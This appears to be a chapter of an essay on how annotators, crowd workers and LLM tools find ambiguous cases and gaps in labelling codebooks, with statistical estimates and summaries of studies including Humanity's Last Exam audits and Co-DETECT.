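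*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the question contributors, describes a benchmark whose 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They supplied an answer and a detailed explanation with each question, and reviewers with graduate degrees in the field assessed each question.

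In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited 321 of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its own tools and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

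The exam's makers then checked questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that even one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% may therefore come from how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation, and the uncertain group contains questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle, so these counts don't show that almost three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

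They tested seven AI models on the old and new versions of the exam, leaving out questions with images, and the results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on questions where the revisers had changed the wording or the answer, and 9.95 points on the exam as a whole. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. These figures include questions whose wording was faulty but whose answer was right, so they still aren't the share of wrong answers.

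Zhai and colleagues used AI models' solutions as evidence when they decided what to correct, so the higher scores are also not independent proof that the new answers are better. Some corrections may have followed the models too closely. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Some revisions are debatable. One question was about a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say what share would be accepted if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 1. The expert who wrote the question seems to have answered for real computers, while the revisers answered for the algorithm in theory. The disagreement probably comes from an ambiguous question more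 than from the expert's ignorance of the subject.

### How much of this is poor metaknowledge

The audits show that many experts gave answers that other experts reject, but not how sure the writers were of their answers. The exam's makers don't list a confidence rating among the parts of a submission, so nobody can calculate the writers' calibration or resolution from those parts.

How the makers chose questions probably explains many of the errors. They rejected any question that leading AI models could answer correctly. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so questions with wrong official answers are more likely to get through.

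This filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models, or roughly 186 in every 1,000. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models never made the same mistake as the writer. All 50 would get through. They would then make up

$$\frac{50}{186} \approx 27\%$$

of the questions that passed, even though the writers had been right 95% of the time. The real process was messier. Some attempts were presumably new versions of the same question, models sometimes share a writer's mistake, and the later review must have removed some errors. But the calculation shows that an answer key can be wrong about a quarter of the time without its authors being unusually poor judges of what they know.

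In the later review, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The question writers had a reason not to look too hard for mistakes, since the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

Many of the faults were in how the writers expressed a question, not in what they believed. Among the revised computer science questions with faulty wording, 94.6% of the faults were in notation or terminology. In physics, the most common fault was ambiguity, at 57.1%, which suggests that the writers hadn't considered another reading. In biology and medicine, the most common was a false factual premise, at 33.3%. Only a false premise looks like confident error, and even then the writer may have had doubts and submitted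 the question anyway.

Poor metaknowledge probably still played some part. A writer whose question got through had just seen several strong models give a different answer from hers. Someone alert to her own mistakes would have taken this as a reason to recheck her answer, but the rules of the exam encouraged her to conclude that the question was hard enough.

The teacher could easily create the same problem for herself. Suppose she wants a difficult test for the LLM and collects the messages where its label differs from hers. Her own wrong labels will be much more common in that collection than in the rest of her data. A better LLM will make this worse, because fewer of the disagreements will come from its mistakes. Before using these messages as a test, she should have another experienced teacher label them without seeing either label.

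## How ambiguous cases are found

Rereading a codebook is a poor way for its author to find gaps, because she fills them in without noticing. The teacher labelling tutors' messages will learn more if she doesn't rely on her own sense of what is unclear to choose cases. She can read messages at random, compare labels from people who worked separately, ask people to search for awkward examples, or have an LLM flag the messages it labels with low confidence.

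### Reading a random sample

If a kind of message makes up a share $s$ of the data, the chance that a random sample of $n$ messages contains none of that kind is

$$(1-s)^n$$

Suppose links to videos make up 0.5% of the teacher's 20,000 messages, or 100 in all. If she reads 200 messages, the chance that she sees no link is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. The chance of missing a kind altogether changes with its share and the size of the sample:

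| Share of the data | 50 messages read | 200 read | 600 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 55% |

A codebook may have gaps for many rare kinds of case. If 20 kinds each make up 0.5% of the data, a sample of 200 will miss about seven of them on average. The teacher will have found about 13 gaps and may well feel she has been thorough.

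The formula assumes that she picks the messages at random. If she takes the first 200 in the file instead, they might all come from two tutors who never send links. The formula also assumes that she recognises a gap in her rule when she reads a message that falls into it, which is less certain. She may see a link to a video, think "hint", and move on without noticing that her rule doesn't settle whether a link counts as one. If she notices only half the time, her chance of overlooking the links rises from 37% to 61%.

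### Estimating what the sample missed

If a random sample of $n$ items contains no case of some kind, that kind probably makes up less than $3/n$ of the data. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the kind's true share is $s$, the chance that the sample contains no such case is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $s \approx 3/n$, so if the true share were higher, a sample with no such case would occur less than 5% of the time.

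So if the teacher reads 200 messages and her codebook settles all of them, she can be fairly confident that it leaves less than 1.5% of the data undecided. That could still be almost 300 messages. To lower the limit to 0.5%, she would have to read 600 messages without finding a gap.

More often she will find some gaps and wonder how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, answers a version of this question. It uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, $N_1$:

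$$\text{share of the data in unseen kinds} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose the codebook doesn't settle 14 of the 200 messages, and the teacher sorts these into nine kinds. One kind appears four times, two appear twice, and six appear once. Dividing the six kinds that appear once by the 200 messages gives an estimate that about 3% of the remaining messages, or nearly 600, belong to kinds she hasn't seen.

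This works because a message picked at random from the 200 can stand in for the next one she reads. It is new to her only if none of the other 199 is of the same kind, which is true of six of the 200.

The estimate is rough because it is based on so few messages, and the true share here could easily be 1% or 5%. It also depends on how finely she divides the kinds. If she treated all 14 undecided messages as different, the estimate would rise to 7%. If she grouped most of them together as "unusual help", it would fall towards zero. Like the rule of three, it assumes a random sample and a reader who spots every gap. The estimate is a reason for her to keep reading, but it doesn't indicate what she will find.

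### Comparing labels from people who worked separately

Independent double labelling can reveal ambiguous cases that one person might miss. Two people label the same items without consulting each other, and someone examines the items on which they differ. This works even if neither annotator feels unsure, because two people can both be certain and still give different labels.

In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three certified sleep technologists each assigned a sleep stage to the same 1,920 half-minute stretches of recordings from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. At least one technologist differed from the others on 29% of the stretches. The three then met to discuss 30 of the disputed stretches and reached a unanimous decision on all of them, although they were allowed to declare a case impossible to resolve.

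Their decisions often differed from the majority's original labels. Cohen's kappa between the two was only 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One technologist had agreed with the others about as well as anyone across the whole dataset, but that technologist's kappa with the group's decisions on these 30 was 0.02. Discussion doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a persuasive colleague can be wrong. But a project that settles disagreements by majority vote skips the discussion, which could have shown what the codebook left out.

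Gaps are hard to find from disagreements because slips cause disagreements too. Suppose the teacher's two assistants each label nine out of ten links to videos as hints, depending on the wording around the link. They will disagree on about 18 of the 100 links. Suppose they also each make a slip on 3% of the other 19,900 messages. Those slips will cause more than 1,100 further disagreements, with the 18 caused by the gap scattered among them.

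In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) had online workers do this sorting. Workers first labelled items separately. Where they disagreed, they explained their labels, read one another's explanations, and grouped the disputed items by what made them difficult. The person who commissioned the work could then decide how to label a whole group at once, as in structured labelling.

The method produced good labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more than ordinary labelling. Someone who later wanted a broader or narrower category could also change the decision on a group instead of paying for new labels. Chang and colleagues argued that screening workers or detecting poor work doesn't help when the guidelines are incomplete, and can lead to honest work being rejected.

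### Asking people to search for ambiguous examples

Revolt waits for difficult items to turn up during labelling. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had workers look for them beforehand. Their method has three stages:

1. Workers read the instructions and search the internet for an example whose label seems unclear. They give it a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. The author of the instructions chooses some of the examples and decides how to label them.
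3. Other workers label the data, with the decided examples added to their instructions.

The researchers tried the first stage with the question "Is there a dog in this image?". In an early trial, one worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog". The researchers had taken "toy dog" to mean a plaything, and they found this case only because the worker knew that the phrase also refers to small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

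Workers also misunderstood the task of finding unclear instructions. Some submitted variations of the example they had been given, and others searched for pictures that are ambiguous in general, such as optical illusions. The researchers had to clarify the task's instructions.

Pradhan and colleagues then compared 15 workers who searched alone with 15 who could see what earlier workers had found. They judged 60% of the first group's examples valid, compared with 93% of the second group's. They conclude that seeing others' examples also produced more useful ones, at 33% compared with 27%, but with 15 examples in each group, that is a difference of five to four. More importantly, both groups produced several useful examples with very little work.

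For the third stage, the researchers gave the same question different intended meanings, some of them deliberately unintuitive. They measured how often workers gave the label that the author wanted:

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Tags of ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: also wolves, foxes and similar animals | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
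| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Decisions about ambiguous examples helped most where the intended meaning was least obvious. Short tags also worked better than pictures without tags on all six tasks, perhaps because a worker can't tell from one picture which feature matters.

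Part of the improvement is unsurprising, since the test included the same kinds of case that the examples had settled. Results were mixed on whether workers could extend the decisions to other kinds. When the author wanted real dogs and similar animals, workers who saw a decision about robot dogs became more accurate on stuffed toys, from 22% to 100%, although no example covered them. But on a group of other ambiguous pictures with no matching example, accuracy fell from 89% with no examples to 80% with tags. Decisions seem to carry over to closely similar cases, so the teacher may not need a rule for every kind of link, but she can't count on them to help with cases of a different sort.

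Her project would also need a different kind of search. The dog researchers could send workers to an image search engine, but tutors' messages to students aren't on the open internet. She could ask her assistants to search the 20,000 messages or to invent messages that would break the rule. Invented messages can cover kinds the sample lacks, but some may be messages no tutor would write.

### Having an LLM flag the doubtful items

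An LLM can read far more messages than an assistant can, and flag the ones it has trouble labelling. *Co-DETECT* (July 2025) builds a tool on this idea. The user supplies a draft codebook and 500 to 1,000 texts, and the tool works in three steps.

First, an LLM (GPT-4.1 in the published version) outputs a label and a confidence level for every text. Where confidence is low, it also produces a rule that describes the difficult case and the action to take. For the message "Watch this, it might help", the rule might be "When the tutor sends a link whose content is not visible, label the message as not a hint."

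These rules are often too specific to be useful, so the second step looks for what they have in common. The tool converts each description of a difficulty into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers. A second LLM, DeepSeek-R1, reads each group and writes a more general description with a suggested rule. The tool keeps each group between 10 and 20 items. In the developers' experience, larger groups led the model to make things up, and very small ones produced overly narrow rules.

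Third, DeepSeek-R1 merges descriptions that overlap, partly so that similar cases don't end up with conflicting rules. The user sees the results beside the examples and accepts, edits or ignores each rule. The user can then have the texts labelled again with the expanded codebook.

The tool can still miss rare kinds of case because it works from a sample. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no case of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. A kind that makes up 0.5% would almost certainly appear, but only about five times. Since every group has at least 10 items, those five messages would have to share a group with others, and the group's description might be too general to mention them.

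### How well Co-DETECT works

The ten users mentioned earlier, half of them co-authors, each tried the tool for about 45 minutes on a dataset from their own field. Afterwards, 60% agreed that the tool clearly identified relevant cases, and 80% found it useful to revise the codebook and run the tool again.

Most encouragingly, 90% of surveyed users said the tool may help them find cases they hadn't known about. The question allowed "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the paper doesn't report how many people chose "yes". 40% were concerned that the tool had missed some cases. Users can't really know whether it had, since they would already have to know of the missing cases, but the concern is reasonable.

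Three participants also checked one or two texts from each group against the tool's descriptions, which fitted 33 of 41 texts (80%). The tool therefore usually describes its own groups accurately, but this check didn't test whether the texts were truly ambiguous or how many ambiguous texts the tool missed. No one compared the tool with 45 minutes of ordinary reading, the obvious alternative for someone with limited time to improve a codebook.

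The developers then tested whether the extra rules helped GPT-4.1 reproduce the existing human labels in two public datasets, one of hate speech and one of emotions. They measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the items it should and rarely flags items it shouldn't.

| Task | F1 with the original codebook | F1 with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.214 | 0.252 |
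| Positive emotions | 0.030 | 0.330 |
| Negative emotions | 0.282 | 0.305 |

The large gain for positive emotions is due more to the weakness of the original codebook than to the tool. GPT-4.1 rarely reported a positive emotion that the codebook didn't explicitly name, so it missed nearly all of them. A model with no false positives would still score 0.03 if it found only 1.5% of the items it should. Almost any rule that widened the category would have raised such a low score. The other two gains, of 0.04 and 0.02, better show what the tool adds to a codebook that already works to some extent, and even the improved scores are low.

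A second, separate search would give some idea of what the tool misses. Suppose the teacher's assistants find 12 kinds of undecided message and the tool finds 10, with six kinds on both lists. The tool found half of the assistants' kinds, so if it also found half of all kinds, the total is 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks from the first. The method assumes the searches are independent. If some kinds are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, the lists will overlap too much, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

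### When a model is sure and shouldn't be

Co-DETECT can flag a message only if the LLM reports low confidence in its label. *Co-DETECT* cites research in which LLMs' stated confidence indicated how good their labels were, so the approach has some basis. But a model can be as confidently wrong as a person can. If it labels all 100 video links as hints with high confidence, none will reach the teacher.

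In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the necessary skill. They gave AI models posts containing a picture and text, along with a rule based on social media platforms' policies, and asked whether each post contained enough information to apply the rule. For example, a rule might allow a graphic picture for medical education but not for shock, and the purpose might be unclear from the post.

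The score was the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, multiplied by 100. Tossing a coin would score about 50 on this mix of posts. GPT-5.4 scored 51.7, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6 and Gemini 3.1 scored 38.6. Two human experts averaged 88.9 on a subset. When the policy was broken into explicit conditions for the models, the largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8.

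Newer models may do better, but the best score in the test, 64.5, came from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, so a model that is better at most things may not be better at noticing when it can't decide. The test measures whether models notice missing information about a post, but the teacher wants to know whether they notice missing information in a codebook.

The opposite mistake is less serious but wastes time. A model may doubt a message because it doesn't understand a student's slang, even though any teacher would find the message clear. The Co-DETECT paper warns that rules based on a model's confidence could reinforce that model's biases instead of capturing real difficulties in the category, and it advises users to add only rules that an expert has checked. The expert's check matters all the more because the tool attaches a decision to every problem it finds, and an LLM can fill a gap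 in a way that nobody intended.

### What a disagreement means

Even a real disagreement between careful people may have nothing to do with the codebook. Schaekermann and colleagues analysed what the sleep technologists had said about 17 of the disputed cases and found two main causes. In some cases, a half-minute contained more than one sleep stage, and the technologists differed over which was dominant. In others, they had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same signal looked different to each of them. A better rule might help with the first problem, but the project needs to fix the display to solve the second.

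In the 30 discussions, three disagreements arose partly because some technologists had reviewed the recording more often than others and had learned what was normal for that patient. Three disagreements, including one of those, disappeared once the group had settled a nearby case. Tutors' messages also come in sequence. If two assistants disagree about whether a student has switched methods, they may also disagree about the next five messages, and the teacher could count one problem as six.

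She can sometimes tell slips from steadier differences between the assistants by having each of them label the same message again a few weeks later. An assistant who changes her label probably slipped or had no settled view. If both assistants keep their original labels, they probably read the rule differently or apply different values. Few projects check this. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves.

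Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to calculate how much of an LLM's error comes from the task and how much from the model. They used four educational datasets, one of which classifies teachers' moves in tutoring conversations. Two graduate students in education labelled a small sample of each, following the same codebook as the LLM. If people are wrong at a rate $h$ and the model at a rate $m$, the estimated share of labels that the model gets wrong because of the task is

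$$\frac{h}{h+m}\times m$$

and the rest of the model's error counts as its own. They calculated this separately for near misses, where the label was one step away on an ordered scale, and for larger mistakes. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the errors attributed to the model fell, while those attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models can't remove ambiguity that lies in the task.

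The conclusion is plausible, but part of the result comes from the formula itself. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time, and a better model reduces its errors from 40% to 30%. The errors attributed to the task fall from 8% to 7.5%, and those attributed to the model fall from 32% to 22.5%. The formula would give these figures whatever the real reason for the improvement. It also uses only how often people and the model are wrong, not whether they are wrong about the same items. The teacher might therefore learn from it that her codebook is unclear, but she can't use it to find which messages are unclear.

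### Why agreement does not prove that labels are valid

Most of these methods detect disagreement or doubt, so they miss messages that everyone confidently labels the same way. Some of those labels will be wrong. In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, not validity.

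In the dog experiment, when the author wanted wolves, foxes and similar animals to count as dogs and gave workers randomly chosen examples, only 15% of their labels for those animals were what the author wanted. If two workers had labelled such a picture independently at those odds, they would have disagreed 25% of the time and both given the unwanted label 73% of the time. Adding workers wouldn't have helped, since even with nine per picture, the majority was wrong on ambiguous pictures in two of the six tasks. The workers were right that a wolf isn't a dog. The instructions left a gap, and the workers sensibly filled it in the same way, which differed from what the author intended.

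Trying to raise agreement can make labels less valid. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because people in court interrupt one another, the team found it hard to decide whether to label each sentence or a whole exchange. They chose longer passages to improve agreement. As a result, a remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange counted only once, although the repetition may be what affects a jury. Several of the researchers interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct, but they pursued it anyway because other people expect it before they trust a dataset.

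Labels that nobody disputed can still be wrong, so it helps to check some of them. Lu and colleagues had AI models provisionally label their posts, then sent the posts with disputed labels to experts. They also had a random sample of 300 undisputed labels audited, in case the models shared a mistake. By the rule of three, if an audit of 300 labels finds no errors, the error rate among all the undisputed labels is probably below 1%.

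An experienced colleague who hadn't read the codebook would have to do such an audit, because the teacher would approve any label that followed from her own mistaken rule about questions. Some of the colleague's objections would only reflect different opinions about teaching, and the teacher would still have to decide which were right.

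## Asking experts to state rules or to judge cases

When a project's codebook doesn't settle how to label some messages, an expert has to decide. She can write a general rule, or she can label the messages one at a time, explain each label and let someone else work out the rule. If much of what she knows is tacit, labelling should draw out more of it. He et al. compared these methods in the tutoring project described earlier, whose two experts spent six months revising their codebook. Labelling with explanations led to the best codebook, but the comparison doesn't show which of several possible reasons explains this.

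### Where six LLMs disagreed

The researchers started from the experts' first codebook, which defined 29 things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint or prompting a student to correct a mistake. Six LLMs from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen, choosing one of the 29 labels or "none". The researchers then scored how much the LLMs disagreed about each utterance. If $p_c$ is the share of the LLMs that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of LLMs, the score is

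$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

The top line is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how widely they are spread. It is 0 when every LLM chooses the same label and $\log_2 n$ when they all choose different ones, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three LLMs label a message as a hint, two as encouragement and one as praise. The score is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6}{\log_2 6} = \frac{0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431}{2.585} \approx 0.56$$

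The score depends on both how many labels receive votes and how evenly the votes are split. A three-to-three split scores 0.39, while four votes for one label and one each for two others scores 0.48. Yet an even split between two labels may be the clearest sign that the codebook has no rule to separate them, so a project that looks only at the highest scores could miss some important gaps.

Of the 30 possible labels, "giving a hint" had the fifth-highest average disagreement. When at least one of the six LLMs labelled an utterance as a hint, on average only 1.7 of them did.

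High disagreement did identify utterances that were hard for LLMs to label. In a separate check on 825 utterances, the more three LLMs disagreed, the less often their majority vote matched the experts' agreed labels. But an utterance can be hard for an LLM to label even when the codebook makes the correct label clear. The two experts had initially disagreed on 336 of the utterances, and the check doesn't show whether the LLMs disagreed on the same ones.

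LLMs were much worse at settling disagreements than at finding them. For each of the 336 utterances, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o argue until they agreed, each starting from a different expert's original label. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between the two labels might have.

### Three ways of consulting the experts

After finishing their final codebook in July 2026, the experts did three tasks, one to two weeks apart. Each task focused on 12 labels, six per expert. A newer LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote all the revisions, starting from the first codebook each time.

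In the first task, the LLM drafted new codebook entries from the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited each part. When an utterance was borderline between two labels, the LLM had to predict which one the experts would choose.

In the second, the experts answered questions about rules. The LLM looked for recurring patterns in the disagreements and wrote six questions for each label. The questions covered the label's core meaning, what an utterance must contain to qualify, what looks similar but doesn't count, where a neighbouring label begins, how to treat an utterance that does several things at once, and unusual cases. For example, one question might be how to distinguish explaining why a rule holds from going through the steps of applying it. The experts answered without seeing the utterances the questions were based on.

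In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and wrote a reason for every label. The experts saw each utterance within its conversation, but not the labels the LLMs had chosen, and could choose any label in the codebook. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook, with instructions to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

The original six LLMs used each codebook to label another 4,032 utterances, for which the experts had agreed on labels during the project. The researchers combined the six LLMs' votes in eight different ways and averaged the results:

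| Codebook | Entries open to revision | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First codebook | – | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by an LLM alone | 30 | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited 12 entries, the rest unchanged | 12 | 53 minutes | 52.0% |
| Experts edited 12 entries, an LLM revised the rest | 30 | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions, three weaker versions | 12 | 179 minutes | 55.2% to 58.0% |
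| Experts answered questions, best version | 25 | 179 minutes | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases and gave reasons | 24 | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final codebook | 30 | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

Editing the LLM's drafts achieved almost nothing. Tools such as *Co-DETECT* may have the same problem, because they also ask experts to approve rules that an LLM has written, although *Co-DETECT* shows its users the difficult texts beside each rule. An expert may overlook what is wrong with a plausible draft, just as she may overlook what is missing from rules she wrote herself.

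### Do experts judge cases better than they state rules?

The main evidence that experts convey more by labelling cases than by answering questions is the 4.4-point gap in accuracy between labelling and the best question version. The choice of test utterances is unlikely to explain this gap, since there were more than 4,000 of them. But the study used only two experts and one codebook, and the LLM's rewriting made a large difference. The four question versions used the same 72 answers from the experts, yet their accuracy ranged from 55.2% to 60.5%. That spread is wider than the gap between the two methods, so another way of turning the answers into a codebook might have closed the gap.

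Labelling did better than the three weaker question versions partly because it led to more revised entries. Those versions changed only the 12 entries that the questions were about, whereas the experts' labels for disputed utterances led to changes in 24. When the researchers also let the LLM use what the experts had said in passing about other labels, 25 entries changed and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.5%. The remaining gap may be due to the quality of the evidence, since it can't be due to the number of entries. For 13 of those 25 entries, the LLM had only remarks that an expert had made while answering a question about something else. After the labelling task, it had an average of five labelled utterances, with reasons, for each entry it revised.

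Labelling's lead over questions was larger on the least disputed labels than on the most disputed, which also fits this explanation. On the ten least disputed labels, labelling had an F1 of 0.727 and the best question version had 0.674. On the ten most disputed, the figures were 0.568 and 0.526. If labelling worked mainly by revealing how experts judge the hardest distinctions, its lead should have been largest on the most disputed labels. The ten least disputed labels are also common, so they account for nearly two-thirds of labelling's overall lead in F1. One possible reason is that experts could give a disputed utterance any label, so their reasons covered ordinary categories that nobody had thought to ask them about.

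Both experts did the tasks in the same order, with labelling last. He and colleagues made sure that neither expert labelled cases chosen for a label they had already answered questions about, but practice could still carry over. Both experts said the questions had made them notice new distinctions, even though three hours of questions is little compared with 300 hours of earlier work. One also said that their understanding had grown over the tasks and changed the quality of their responses. Labelling might have done less well if it had come first.

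Another possibility is that the LLMs benefited more from the examples in the revised codebook than from its rules. After the labelling task, the codebook could include real utterances that an expert had placed in a category. In most question versions, the LLM could quote disputed utterances too, but it had to infer each one's category from the experts' general answers.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions in political scientists' codebooks, so that each label had another label's definition, and checked which meaning an LLM followed. On news reports about protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the new definition 11% of the time and the label's original meaning 56% of the time. Labelled examples had far more influence than the definitions. Adding examples similar to each text raised the model's F1 on reports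 of political violence from 0.55 to 0.77. On the two tasks where examples helped most, a simple program that copied the most common label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without any LLM.

This is only a possible explanation of the tutoring result. Mishra and colleagues used smaller models and chose new examples for each text, whereas a codebook has the same examples for every utterance. Randomly chosen examples made their models worse. He and colleagues could test the explanation by deleting the examples from the revised codebooks and measuring accuracy again. If labelling no longer gave higher accuracy, the experts' reasons would not have produced better rules.

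### Three hours against six months

The comparison with the experts' own codebook needs more caution. The abstract describes the method as shortening months of revision to days, but the experts had already spent those months discussing thousands of utterances and settling many of their disagreements before the three tasks began. Without that practice, a teacher in her first week could spend three hours labelling disputed messages and change her mind about half of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that faster revision may leave experts less time to learn from the data.

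The test labels may also have made the final codebook look worse than it was. The experts agreed on most of them while the codebook was still changing and did not update them later. If their idea of a category shifted in May, the final codebook would describe the new idea, but the labels from March would reflect the old one. An LLM that followed the final codebook correctly would then be marked wrong on some of those utterances. This problem affects the comparison between questions and cases much less, because the experts' later answers and reasons presumably reflected their new ideas too.

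But the test favoured the final codebook in one respect, because the experts had revised it while discussing those same utterances, so its score of 57.8% is surprisingly low. Perhaps they had settled many cases in conversation without writing the decisions down. Or perhaps they wrote well for human readers, who can fill in what a rule leaves out, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a form that suits other LLMs. Nobody gave the codebooks to human annotators, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

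### Revising instructions without known answers

A person can also try to improve a rule by watching how an LLM applies it. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, asked 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write instructions for labelling tweets about Covid on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The participants read the labels that GPT-4o assigned, revised their instructions and repeated this at least four times. They had no correct answers to compare the labels with. At the end, each person labelled 50 tweets by their own judgement, and the researchers scored every version of that person's instructions against these labels.

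After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. A single tweet changes a person's score by 2 points, so some of these changes are probably chance, and the overall result is about what you would expect if the revisions made no difference. The test should have favoured the later versions, because people gave their own labels at the end, after any change of mind.

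Seeing more cases may have helped. Of the ten people who saw 50 tweets in each round, six improved, compared with three of the ten who saw 10 tweets. The LLM's explanations did not seem to help, since only two of the eight people who used them improved, compared with seven of the other 12. But those eight happened to start with better instructions, so they had less room to improve. Their own labels were also more alike, which suggests that the explanations drew people towards the LLM's idea of a positive tweet.

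These participants weren't experts, and they disagreed so much about the tweets that they had little shared knowledge for a rule to express. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether the tutoring experts could have improved their codebook in this way. But it shows that people can keep revising a rule, and see the results each time, without bringing it any closer to their own judgements.

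### When a stated rule departs from its author's judgement

A more direct test is to compare an expert's rules with the same expert's decisions. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes how researchers extracted rules from a radiologist and applied them to 30 cases. The rules matched the radiologist's own diagnosis in 18 cases. The other 12 depended on features outside the 11 that the rules covered. The test involved only one radiologist and a fixed list of features, but the gaps in the rules became clear only when someone applied them to cases.

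Ordinary instructions have the same weakness. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people to imagine that a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has told them not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% said they would buy it, although the friend's rule forbids this. The LLMs tested almost always refused. The friend probably never thought about a price one cent over the limit, and would have allowed it if asked.

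DiSorbo and colleagues then trained LLMs on people's decisions. Training on yes-or-no answers helped in some situations, but training on explanations worked better and carried over to unrelated situations, sometimes after only 50 examples. This suggests that the reasons in the tutoring study may have mattered as well as the labels.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) offers a rough comparison in which no experts gave reasons. An LLM compared its labels for ten medical abstracts with the correct ones, guessed the cause of its most frequent mistake and added a rule to the guidelines. On new abstracts, F1 typically rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. In one dataset, a new rule reduced one kind of missed disease name from seven to one in the ten abstracts, but it also led the LLM to mark phrases it should have left alone. The guidelines were already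 mature, which may also explain the small gains.

Not all the evidence favours cases. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people who couldn't program to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes labelling examples, 15 writing keyword rules and 15 describing unwanted comments to an LLM. The descriptions gave the best F1, 0.14 higher than labelling, although accuracy was about the same for all three methods.

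However, GPT-4 read the descriptions, while the labels trained a much simpler program, so the result doesn't show that people state their preferences better than they apply them. The participants had also labelled 100 comments before they began, and may have worked out what they wanted to say by doing so. Their descriptions reached 95% of their best F1 in about five minutes on average, then levelled off. When people couldn't put a finer distinction into words, many pasted examples into their descriptions. Participants found labelling easiest when they had a strong intuition about what to remove but no clear definition of it.

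### What questions and cases draw out

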